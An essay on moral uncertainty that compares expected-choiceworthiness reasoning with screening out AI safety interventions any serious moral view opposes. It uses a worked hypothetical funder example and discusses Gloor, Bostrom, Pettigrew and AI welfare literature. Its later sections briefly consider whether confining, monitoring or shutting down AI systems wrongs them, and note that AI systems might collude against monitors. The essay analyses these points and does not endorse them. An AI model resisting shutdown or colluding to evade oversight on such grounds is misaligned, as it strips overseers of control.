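# The expected value lost when AI safety work is limited to interventions that every moral view favours

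## Two rules for acting when unsure which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, and how much, rather than about matters of fact. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she can't tell whether she has a duty to give it up because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Governments face the same difficulty when they consider a carbon tax that would make people alive today poorer and people born later better off. Even if ministers agreed on every forecast, they could still be unsure how to weigh the two groups' interests.

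AI safety, the effort to lower the risk that AI systems cause severe harm, raises many such questions. For example, a funder may have to choose between preventing human extinction, preventing great suffering, and protecting people who are already alive. The choice depends partly on whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, which philosophers disagree about. Some people support only interventions that look good on every moral theory they take seriously. The alternative is to weigh the theories against each other, which sometimes means backing a project that does more harm than good if one of them is true.

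### Credence and choiceworthiness

A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability she gives to its being right. Someone torn evenly between two theories has a credence of 0.5 in each, and her credences in all the theories she considers add up to 1. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that it makes sense to use probabilities here even though a fundamental moral truth, if there is one, could not have been otherwise. They compare this to betting on whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been otherwise either, but a person who has not worked it out can sensibly give a 7 a probability of one in ten, and pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the digit is a 7.

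They also think that hardly anyone should put all their credence in one theory. Ethics is difficult, and people who have thought about it equally hard reach different conclusions. People are also generally overconfident. In psychological experiments, subjects who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. There is no obvious reason why ethics should be an exception, especially since nobody can check the answers.

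Choiceworthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral theory. These reasons can include rights, promises and duties to one's family, so the term also suits theories on which consequences aren't all that matters. Some theories only rank the options. Others also give the sizes of the gaps between them, which are needed to calculate an average. For example, the gap between first and second place might be ten times the gap between second and third.

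### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Averaging is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. The first will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of the other two is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. If a perfect cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of these two drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while the first drug has an expected value of 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others is better.

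Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) uses the same arithmetic with moral theories in place of medical outcomes. For each option, take its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiply by the credence in that theory, and add up the products:

expected choiceworthiness of X = p₁ × CW₁(X) + p₂ × CW₂(X) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(X)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(X) is the choiceworthiness of X on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Its defenders, including MacAskill and colleagues, see no reason to handle moral uncertainty differently from how people already handle factual uncertainty. Under MEC no theory has a veto, because a large enough gain on one theory can make up for a loss on another.

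The sum makes sense only if the theories share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say, for example, that the gap between two options on one theory is three times the gap between two options on the other. MEC does not also require a shared zero point, because adding 1,000 to every score on one theory raises every option's total by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The size of the unit does matter, since multiplying every score on one theory by 1,000 could change the order.

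### Robustness screening

The more cautious rule, robustness screening, has two steps:

1. Drop every intervention that some moral view taken seriously ranks below the baseline.
2. From what is left, choose the intervention with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

An intervention counts as positive or negative relative to a baseline, which is usually doing nothing. It is contested if it is better than the baseline on some of the views taken seriously and worse on others. The two rules can give different results only for contested interventions. An intervention that is worse than the baseline on some views and better on none has a lower expected total than the baseline, so MEC would never select it either.

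Only the sign of a score matters in the first step, so an intervention that is slightly worse than doing nothing on one view is removed just like one that is catastrophic on that view. Credence matters only when someone decides which views are serious enough to list. MEC requires no such decision, because a new theory with a credence of 0.01 contributes one hundredth of its score to the total. Under screening, the same theory either has no influence or can remove an intervention by itself.

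Both rules satisfy the principle, which few people dispute, that one should not choose a dominated option. One option dominates another if it is better on some theories and worse on none. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral importance, but she is not sure. The risotto dominates, and it would be odd of her to order the foie gras. MEC always ranks a dominating option higher, provided the person choosing has some credence in the theories on which it is better. Screening does too, because if the dominated option passes the first step, the dominating one also passes and then wins at the second. Screening also requires every intervention to dominate doing nothing, unless it is exactly level with doing nothing on every view.

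The idea has a precedent in seventeenth-century Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more lenient and allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Some theories count anything short of the best available option as wrong. Under such theories, the Jansenist rule, taken strictly, forbids every option unless one is best on all of them. Screening avoids this problem if it compares each option with a baseline instead of with the best alternative, because when the baseline is doing nothing, doing nothing always passes.

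Similar advice now appears in the AI field. Nobody knows whether AI systems are, or will become, moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count in their own right. In *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, Caviola (2026) recommends looking for actions that are good if AI systems are moral patients, not bad if they are not, and compatible with human and animal welfare. Caviola adds that such actions are hard to find and that most options carry some risk. The uncertainty about AI systems is only partly moral, since it involves both the ethical question of whether feeling is what counts and the factual question of whether an AI system feels anything.

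*Maps, Terrain, and Moral Uncertainty*, a light-hearted forum post from 2026, compares moral theories to rival maps of one landscape. Robust actions lead uphill on many of the maps and avoid deep valleys on all of them. Screening is considerably stricter, because it rules out any action that leads even slightly downhill on any map.

Screening also judges interventions one at a time. In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, St Jules (2020) pointed out that a portfolio, which divides one budget among several interventions, can look good on every worldview even when some of its parts do not, so screening whole portfolios would be a different rule.

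### Robustness to backfire

People who work on the long-term effects of AI also use "robust" in another sense. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. The most worrying of these factors are ways the intervention could backfire that nobody has yet thought of. Like screening, this standard compares an intervention with inaction, but the risk it addresses comes from ignorance about consequences.

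DiGiovanni splits this robustness into two kinds. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving the broad variable it targets in the intended direction would be good on balance. The aim of having humans settle space, rather than misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that conflict with human ones), might fail this test, because each future covers so many different possibilities that it is unclear which is better. An intervention has implementation robustness if it moves the target variable in the intended direction without shifting other variables so much that the side effects outweigh the gain. AI safety work could move its target the wrong way if it made AI companies complacent, which would raise the risk that AI disempowers humanity. Its side effects could outweigh the gain if it made extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of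 mass destruction. An intervention can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other, and DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check only one.

Even someone certain of one moral theory has good reason to worry that an intervention will backfire. Alice has no such worry, because she knows exactly what her £20 will achieve, but she still cannot decide what to do. An intervention can therefore be robust in one sense but not the other. A project to prevent human extinction might be certain to work as planned but still be contested, because on some views humanity's survival does more harm than good. People of every moral view might welcome a scheme for reporting accidents with AI systems, but it could still backfire if companies filed reports instead of fixing the faults.

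A judgement of outcome robustness already contains some ethics, because whether a future is good on balance depends partly on what is valuable. A calculation can still separate moral disagreement from uncertainty about outcomes if each theory's score for an intervention is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks each outcome is. A negative score then means that the intervention is worse than doing nothing if that theory is right, with the risk of backfire already counted. Screening on these scores therefore removes interventions because of moral disagreement alone.

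### Four interventions and three moral views

Suppose a funder can pay for one of four interventions and divides her credence among three moral views. She gives 0.5 to the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including that of people yet to exist. She gives 0.2 to a suffering-focused view, on which preventing suffering has priority over creating happiness. She gives the remaining 0.3 to a person-affecting view, on which benefits count when they go to people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating happy people is no gain.

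Intervention A is work to prevent human extinction by AI, B is a treaty that slows AI development, C is work to prevent conflict between AI systems, and D is a system for reporting AI incidents. The scores below compare each intervention with doing nothing. They are hypothetical values chosen to make the two rules easy to compare, not estimates of what any real project would achieve.

| Intervention | Total view (0.5) | Suffering-focused view (0.2) | Person-affecting view (0.3) | Expected total |
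|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: preventing extinction by AI | 100 | −20 | 10 | 49 |
| B: treaty slowing AI development | 60 | 5 | −15 | 26.5 |
| C: preventing conflict between AI systems | 8 | 30 | 2 | 10.6 |
| D: AI incident reporting | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sizes of the values are invented, but there are reasons for their signs. Extinction would kill everyone now living, which is bad on the person-affecting view, and on the total view it would also prevent the wellbeing of everyone who might have lived later. On the suffering-focused view, survival could let suffering spread on an enormous scale, and the example assumes that this risk outweighs the other considerations. A treaty gives safety researchers more time, but people alive today may die before the delayed technology can benefit them. Work on conflict between AI systems scores highest on the suffering-focused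 view because these systems might threaten one another with acts that cause suffering.

Assume for now that the three columns share a common scale, so that one point means the same in each. The expected totals are then:

- A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = 50 − 4 + 3 = 49
- B: 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × (−15) = 30 + 1 − 4.5 = 26.5
- C: 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 2 = 4 + 6 + 0.6 = 10.6
- D: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 6.9

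A funder who follows MEC picks A. A funder who screens first drops A because it scores −20 on the suffering-focused view, drops B because it scores −15 on the person-affecting view, and then picks C over D. The credences and scores are the same for both funders, so the rule alone accounts for the difference. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* makes the general point that different methods for handling uncertainty about values lead to profoundly different choices, even when the beliefs and the empirical facts are identical.

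The first step of the screen also has a sharp cutoff. If A scored exactly 0 on the suffering-focused view, it would pass, and both rules would select it with an expected total of 53. If it scored −0.1 instead, its expected total would fall by only 0.02, but the screen would exclude it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the funder already pays for incident reporting (D) and would keep doing so if she started nothing new, so D is now her baseline. Measured against D, A scores 90, −22 and 5; B scores 50, 3 and −20; and C scores −2, 28 and −3. Each is worse than the baseline on at least one view, so screening leaves her with incident reporting, even though it selected C under the earlier baseline. Under MEC, every total drops by the same 6.9 points and A stays in first place. It is often unclear what "doing nothing" means for an organisation with existing commitments, though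 it can sound like a neutral baseline.

With the original baseline, screening moves the funder from an option worth 49 to one worth 10.6. How serious is that loss for her, and for someone confident in just one of the three views? The totals also depend on a common scale across the views, which she may not be justified in using. If every score in the suffering-focused column should be ten times as large, C overtakes A and the two rules agree.

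## Which AI interventions the screen would remove

The signs of the scores in the funder's table were assumptions. For real proposals, people have to work out the signs by predicting what each intervention would cause, and two people who share a moral view can reach opposite answers. Screening does not account for how certain those answers are, so a guess about the distant future can remove a project as easily as an objection that hardly anyone disputes.

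### Preventing human extinction

The main moral opposition to preventing extinction comes from suffering-focused views. Lukas Gloor, who writes about priorities for people with such views, made the case in 2018. He calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly favours making bad outcomes less likely. This includes the view that only suffering counts and, by Gloor's rough estimate, the view that reducing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. People who give suffering less priority than this may still favour survival, because the future could contain so much happiness.

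As far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the universe is on Earth. A civilisation that spread through space could create vastly more of it. Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth continues forever as it is now, and a 10% chance that space colonisation leads to suffering on an astronomical scale. On these numbers, lowering the chance of the astronomical disaster by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every Earthbound future into a paradise.

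If humans died out, they could not cause such a disaster. They also could not rescue anyone suffering elsewhere in the universe, but Gloor thinks this matters less because the universe looks empty. He concludes that, on downside-focused views, space colonisation has more potential to do harm than good.

Gloor thought that a pandemic or nuclear war would probably only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. He estimated that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10–20% more likely. Prevention would also avoid the risk that a rebuilt civilisation had worse values or more dangerous politics, which is good on a suffering-focused view. On balance, he thought prevention was probably slightly bad on such views, but he was not confident.

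Gloor reached a different conclusion about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. He thinks this work is probably good on downside-focused views. A superintelligent system, meaning one much more capable than any human, would probably need resources whatever its goals were, and could colonise space to get them. If it were indifferent to suffering, it might create huge numbers of sentient programs to do its work, or run detailed simulations of suffering creatures. Human extinction would not prevent this, but alignment could if the intended goals include concern for suffering.

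Gloor's main doubt about alignment work concerns near misses. An AI system whose goal was to create as many happy minds as possible, but which had a slightly wrong idea of happiness, might fill the universe with minds that suffer. A system with random goals would have less reason to create minds. A well-aligned system might also face threats from a rival that exploited its concern for human values. Gloor judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to such failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. For example, they could build systems that people can still correct, and avoid writing a complete account of human values into early designs.

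The funder's intervention A, preventing extinction by AI, scored −20 on the suffering-focused view. That score makes most sense for work that keeps humans alive without changing the goals of advanced AI systems, such as stopping terrorists from designing a virus with AI's help. If A is alignment research, Gloor's reasoning suggests a score of zero or above, and A would pass the screen. The funder's choice under screening could therefore depend on how likely near misses are, a technical question nobody can answer with confidence.

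Supporters of preventing extinction sometimes reply that survival keeps options open. If our descendants conclude that suffering matters most, they can choose not to colonise space. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but people exaggerate it. Careful, compassionate people would already avoid most terrible outcomes if they controlled the future. The main danger comes from futures that go wrong before such people can take control, and in those futures nobody could use the option.

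Gloor does not recommend screening, despite these objections. He thinks it can be right to do something that is bad on a plausible moral view if the benefits on other views are large enough. He also says people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

### The effect on animals

In March 2026, Jim Buhler argued that there is no good reason to assume, as many people who want humanity to survive do, that its survival would be good for other animals too. Animal farming depends on humans being in control, so it would almost certainly end if an AI takeover killed or disempowered them. If humans stay in charge, farming will continue at least until they decide to abolish it. Preventing a takeover therefore adds to the suffering of farmed animals, provided that their lives are bad on the whole.

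Human survival would be good for animals overall only if it helped wild animals more than it harmed farmed ones. Humans might intervene in nature to reduce suffering, but concern for wild animals may never become common, and large interventions could easily backfire. Humans might also shrink wild populations by accident, which would be an improvement if most wild animals are better off not being born. One writer leans towards this conclusion with about 65% confidence. Buhler sees no reason to prefer 65% to 37%, which would give the opposite verdict.

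Buhler argues that the important factor is how much difference humans make to animals' lives, even if wild animals greatly outnumber farmed ones. Without humans, suffering on farms would end completely, while even a very successful effort to help wild animals might relieve only a small part of their suffering.

Buhler concludes that the case for AI safety work benefiting animals is unproven, but he does not claim that the work harms them overall. He thinks we may have to remain agnostic, and he doubts that anyone could reliably make up for a possible harm by also funding animal welfare projects. Agnosticism removes nothing under the screen defined in the previous section, because no view ranks the work below the baseline. But people who want robust interventions often set the higher standard that an intervention must look good on every view. By that standard, an unanswerable question about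 wild animals would rule out most efforts to prevent extinction.

### Risk aversion

Even someone who values happy lives as much as the total view implies might oppose work to prevent extinction, if they are averse to risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, considers a small donation to a fund that tries to secure a long and happy future for humanity. The fund might manage to make the future long without making it happy, so the donation also raises the chance of a long and miserable one. Pettigrew's figures are speculative. They measure value in years of extremely happy life:

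| Future | Value | Probability without the donation | Change due to the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 in 10 billion |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | almost all the rest | +2 in 10 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand | −6 in 10 billion |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 in 10 billion |

The donation is clearly good on an ordinary calculation of expected value. It adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, and is worth about 2 billion years of extremely happy life.

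Pettigrew then uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. A function R describes a person's attitude to risk. The best outcome, with probability p, has weight R(p), and the worst, with probability s, has weight 1 − R(1 − s). Setting R(x) = x gives the ordinary calculation, but a risk-averse person might have R(x) = x¹·⁵. The long and happy future, with a probability of one in a million, then has a weight of one in a billion. The long and miserable future has a weight of about 1.5 in a billion, although it is a thousand times less likely. The donation adds over 300 times as much weight to the miserable future as to the happy one, so for this person, donating is worse than doing nothing.

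Pettigrew derives this result without assuming extreme caution. It holds for exponents above 1.5, and an exponent of 1.5 roughly describes a birdwatcher who would rather see 35 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. On the same figures, it would be better to make a peaceful extinction slightly more likely. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere.

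The theory of risk may be mistaken. Suppose the birdwatcher must choose between reserves on two separate days. Each day she can see 49 species for certain or gamble on seeing 100, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If she plays safe both times she sees 98 species, although gambling both times would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that she would gamble both times if she knew in advance that she faced both choices. One could also resist the conclusion by arguing that art, science and other achievements make a good future better, while nothing comparable makes a miserable future worse.

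Pettigrew argues that an attitude to risk is a moral matter, not just a matter of taste, when a decision could harm other people. If a climber is roped to seven companions and three of them would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, she should turn back even though the majority would go on. His main examples of extinction risks are meteor strikes and nuclear war, but he adds that AI safety research could backfire by giving malicious people blueprints for dangerous uses. If the funder takes a risk-averse version of the total view seriously, that view could remove intervention A even if she has no suffering-focused views on her list.

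### Slowing AI development

On the total view, even a very long delay to AI development can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, because the delay uses up only a small part of a potentially enormous future. Suffering-focused views also give reasons to avoid a rush, and Gloor thought that careful development without an arms race would be good from every perspective. Person-affecting views oppose delay most strongly, because people would die during it.

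Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence from a person-affecting perspective. He assumes that people today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

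Few people who want to slow AI down want to stop it forever, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

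t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The following figures apply the model to a case in which safety research cuts the risk by 10% each year, so that a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay | Expected years of life, launching today | Expected years of life, waiting five years |
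|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 1,330 | 1,204 |
| 20% | about 8 months | 1,120 | 1,094 |
| 50% | about 9 years | 700 | 875 |

A five-year delay therefore harms people alive today on balance if the initial risk is 5% or 20%, but helps them if it is 50%. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. At a risk of 20%, a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people lose their chance of a very long life for each year of delay. Safety research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points a year, so the harm and the benefit nearly cancel out. At a risk of 5%, research lowers the risk by only half a point, and waiting is clearly worse than launching.

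These results depend heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best delay at an initial risk of 20% would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The view that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life would also favour waiting longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness.

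Other changes to the model have smaller effects. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, but not if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who takes a person-affecting view seriously therefore still has to decide whose interests to emphasise before scoring a treaty.

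The timing of a slowdown also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A treaty that slowed development from today could be bad for present people even if a short pause before full deployment would be good for them. The funder would need to specify which of these intervention B is before she could justify its score of −15.

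Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, whatever one's moral view. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and faster chips could make progress more explosive once the pause ended. Given these risks, a treaty that seems good on the total view might be contested on that view too.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter worried that people would quote the paper's calculation as support for acceleration, even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who is evidently Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that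 position abhorrent in present circumstances. Under screening, however, the person-affecting view could block a treaty even if nobody endorsed that view as a whole.

### Safety measures that could wrong AI systems

Developers try to keep AI systems under control by confining them, monitoring them, changing their goals and shutting them down. Most people would consider it seriously wrong to treat a human this way, and if AI systems have interests that matter morally, it might be wrong to treat them this way too. Long, Sebo and Sims raised this problem in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier work on AI welfare, including theirs, identified all four practices as harms on the face of it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives another example of the tension, which is that many standard safety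 tests deceive a model about its situation.

*AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour could harm them, as could reinforcement learning, an ordinary training method that uses rewards and penalties. The screen could therefore remove a large share of current safety work if one of the moral views taken seriously gives AI systems enough weight.

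How much weight AI interests need for an intervention to fail the screen depends on the kind of moral view. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system has interests, and that confining it would do 20 points of good for humans and, if it has interests, 50 points of harm to the system. On a view that adds up welfare, the expected score is 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 15, so confinement passes. On a view on which AI systems have a right not to be confined without good cause, and we should not risk violating that right, the score could be negative however large the benefit to humans.

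The objection is weaker if the alternative is worse for AI systems themselves. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. For example, Gloor's work suggests that a superintelligence that did not care about suffering could create huge numbers of sentient programs and treat them badly. Some safety measures might then be good for AI systems as a group, even if they harm the systems that developers confine or modify.

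Some experimental evidence suggests that making AI safer can conflict with protecting its possible welfare. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) trained models on written principles, some meant to give a model dispositions that would help it flourish if it had welfare, and others meant to make it less dangerous to humanity. The paper found a substantial trade-off between the two aims. It does not show that the models have welfare, and the result depends on what the researchers thought flourishing would require.

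Other authors are more hopeful. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that if AI systems have states that work like welfare, those states will affect their behaviour, so developers have a safety reason to pay attention to them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes balancing rights against each other and using due process to make AI rights compatible with safety.

If the conflict is real, the screen could also remove attempts to protect AI systems. A rule that made them harder to shut down might be good for them but dangerous for people alive today, so it would fail on a person-affecting view. The funder could then support neither stronger controls nor stronger protections. She would have to accept the balance developers had already chosen, even if every view on her list favoured some change.

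### Interventions that might pass

Preventing conflict between AI systems seems like one of the safest choices, because almost nobody benefits from destructive conflict. Gloor suggested that research on bargaining could help AI systems reach outcomes that are good for all sides. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* adds that escalating conflict can cause harm even when no individual system is misaligned.

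The strongest objection is that AI systems that cooperate well with each other may be harder for humans to control. Developers often use one model to check another's work, which fails if the two collude. Research has not established that concern for each other's welfare leads current models to do this. But the funder's intervention C scored only 2 on the person-affecting view. If weaker oversight lowered that score by more than 2 points, C would fail the screen too, despite its score of 30 on the suffering-focused view. Work that helps AI systems avoid violence without helping them coordinate in secret would have a better chance of passing.

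Incident reporting looks even less controversial, since it doesn't require anyone to decide whether creating happy people is good. But companies might file reports instead of fixing faults, a problem Bostrom raises about badly designed regulation in general.

A reporting system that worked very well would help prevent human extinction, and on some suffering-focused views that could count against it, as it does against intervention A. Buhler thinks the effect on extinction risk is probably the most important consequence of most AI safety work. If he is right, reporting avoids the objection only if it has little effect on survival or also makes the future better for those who live in it. On the suffering-focused view, the funder scored incident reporting at 2 and preventing extinction at −20. These scores are consistent only if most of the benefit of reporting comes from something other than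 keeping humanity alive, such as helping people notice and correct near misses.

Moral reflection is another candidate. If people are unsure what matters, it seems sensible to think more before making irreversible decisions. Gloor suggests that people with different values could agree to support whatever they would endorse after long reflection. This would make cooperation easier and save each of them from having to settle every question alone.

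But someone with a suffering-focused view may expect to lose from such an agreement. Gloor observes that more people seem to favour creating good futures, or at least avoiding extinction, once they have thought about population ethics. If this trend continued, more reflection could increase support for space colonisation, which worries people with suffering-focused views. Someone confident in such a view might therefore see reflection as harmful, even though most people would consider it neutral between moral theories. Reflection could also be bad on a person-affecting view, if it delayed medical advances until people agreed.

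The following table sets out who is likely to support and oppose each intervention, and the premise on which they disagree.

| Intervention | Supporters | Opponents | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction without changing AI systems' goals | Total and person-affecting views | Many suffering-focused views; some risk-averse versions of the total view | Survival makes a future of vast suffering more likely, and this matters more than the chance of a happy one |
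| Aligning superintelligent AI | Total and person-affecting views; probably most suffering-focused views | Suffering-focused views, if near misses are likely enough | Near misses would cause more suffering than an AI system with random goals |
| Slowing AI development from today | Total and suffering-focused views | Person-affecting views | Advanced AI would greatly extend lives, and its risks are low enough to make waiting worse |
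| Confining, monitoring or modifying AI systems | Total and person-affecting views | Views that give AI systems rights or great moral weight | AI systems have interests, and these measures harm them more than the alternatives would |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | Suffering-focused views above all | Person-affecting and total views, if human control suffers | AI systems that cooperate with each other will also cooperate against human oversight |
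| Incident reporting | All three of the funder's views | Some suffering-focused views, if reporting mainly prevents extinction | Reporting has a large effect on survival and little effect on how good the future is |
| Moral reflection | People who are unsure which view is right | Suffering-focused views; person-affecting views, if reflection causes delay | Reflection will lead people towards creating larger populations |

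## How much a favoured view gives up

Under her mixture of views, the funder gives up 38.4 points when she screens out work to prevent extinction by AI (A) and picks work to prevent conflict between AI systems (C). Someone confident in one view would instead measure the loss by comparing C with the option that view ranks highest.

### Two measures of loss

Let S be the option that screening picks, and let "best" mean the highest score of anything on the full menu. Then:

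expected loss = best expected total − expected total of S

loss on view i = best CWᵢ − CWᵢ(S)

Neither loss can be negative, because S is itself on the full menu. The second formula gives an answer in one view's own units, which is hard to interpret alone. Dividing it by the most that the view could have gained over the baseline turns it into a share:

share lost on view i = (best CWᵢ − CWᵢ(S)) / (best CWᵢ − CWᵢ(baseline))

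This share does not depend on the view's scale. If someone multiplies every score on the total view by 1,000 and adds 7, both differences grow a thousandfold and the 7s cancel. A supporter of the total view can therefore calculate the share without knowing how its units compare with those of other views. Calculating the expected loss requires that comparison, because it adds scores from different columns.

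| | Credence | Best on the full menu | Score of C | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.5 | 100 (A) | 8 | 92 | 92% |
| Person-affecting view | 0.3 | 10 (A) | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Suffering-focused view | 0.2 | 30 (C) | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Expected total | | 49 (A) | 10.6 | 38.4 | 78% |

The suffering-focused view has a credence of only 0.2, but its objection to A causes these losses for both other views. Without that objection, A would pass and screening would lose no expected value. The person-affecting view's objection to the treaty (B) increases the loss, because B would have been the next best choice at 26.5. Excluding A lowers expected value by 22.5 points, and excluding B as well lowers it by another 15.9.

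MEC also leaves one view worse off. If the funder picks A, the suffering-focused view gets −20 points instead of 30, a loss of 50, or 167% of the most it could have gained. Weighting each view's change by its credence gives 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 8 − 0.2 × 50 = 38.4, so the expected loss from screening already accounts for its benefit to the suffering-focused view.

That figure depends on the common scale. If every suffering-focused score should be three times as large, A's total falls to 41, C's rises to 22.6, and the expected loss is 45% instead of 78%. Above a factor of about 4.8, C has the highest total and the expected loss is zero. The three views' own shares stay at 92%, 80% and 0% whatever the scale.

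Screening loses more expected value when the funder has less credence in the objecting view. Suppose she gives the suffering-focused view a credence of 0.01, still lists it, and divides the rest between the other views in the same proportion as before. A's expected total rises to 65.4. Screening still excludes A and now picks incident reporting (D), with a total of 8.1, so she loses 88% of A's total.

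The objecting view can also lose value. When incident reporting is the baseline, no other intervention is favoured by every view, so all three views lose 100% of what they could have gained.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

A longer list of views rules out more interventions. If each view independently has a 10% chance of ruling out a given intervention, the chance that none of n views rules it out is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three views, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

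The value lost depends on how close the next-best interventions come to the best one. Suppose a funder has a long list of interventions, each worth a fraction q of the one above it and each with an independent probability s of being favoured by every moral view. The funder chooses the most valuable one that every view favours. On average, she keeps a share s / (1 − q(1 − s)) of the best intervention's value. The following table gives the average loss for a steep list, where each intervention is worth a tenth of the one above, and a shallow list, where each is worth nine tenths.

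| Views on the list | Chance that an intervention survives | Average loss, steep menu | Average loss, shallow menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 63% | 16% |
| 20 | 12% | 87% | 42% |

Moral views are not really independent, since several versions of the total view will usually accept and reject the same interventions. If twenty views fall into five like-minded families, 59% of interventions would pass instead of 12%. But the losses may be larger than the table gives, because a screen that tends to remove the best options loses more expected value than one that removes options at random. An intervention that affects whether humanity survives has enormous consequences, and moral views disagree about those consequences. In the funder's example, the two interventions with the highest expected totals are the two that fail.

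Other people's spending can shrink the loss. Suppose outside donors have already paid for the best work on preventing extinction, so the funder's money would add only 15 points on the total view instead of 100. If A's other scores stay the same, its expected total is 7.5 − 4 + 3 = 6.5, which is less than C's, so excluding A loses nothing. But the treaty's total is still 26.5, so screening loses 15.9 points, or 60%, until something reduces the treaty's value too.

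The same outside money might do that. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ways of preventing a catastrophe often make each other less useful. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, permanently destroying humanity's potential, the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and so does an early-warning system that halves the second. But once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

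If work on A similarly cut the treaty's gain on the total view from 60 to 20, the treaty would also have an expected total of 6.5. C would then be the best option on the full menu, and screening would lose no expected value. Someone confident in the total view would still lose 60%, because C scores 8 points on that view and the best option scores 20.

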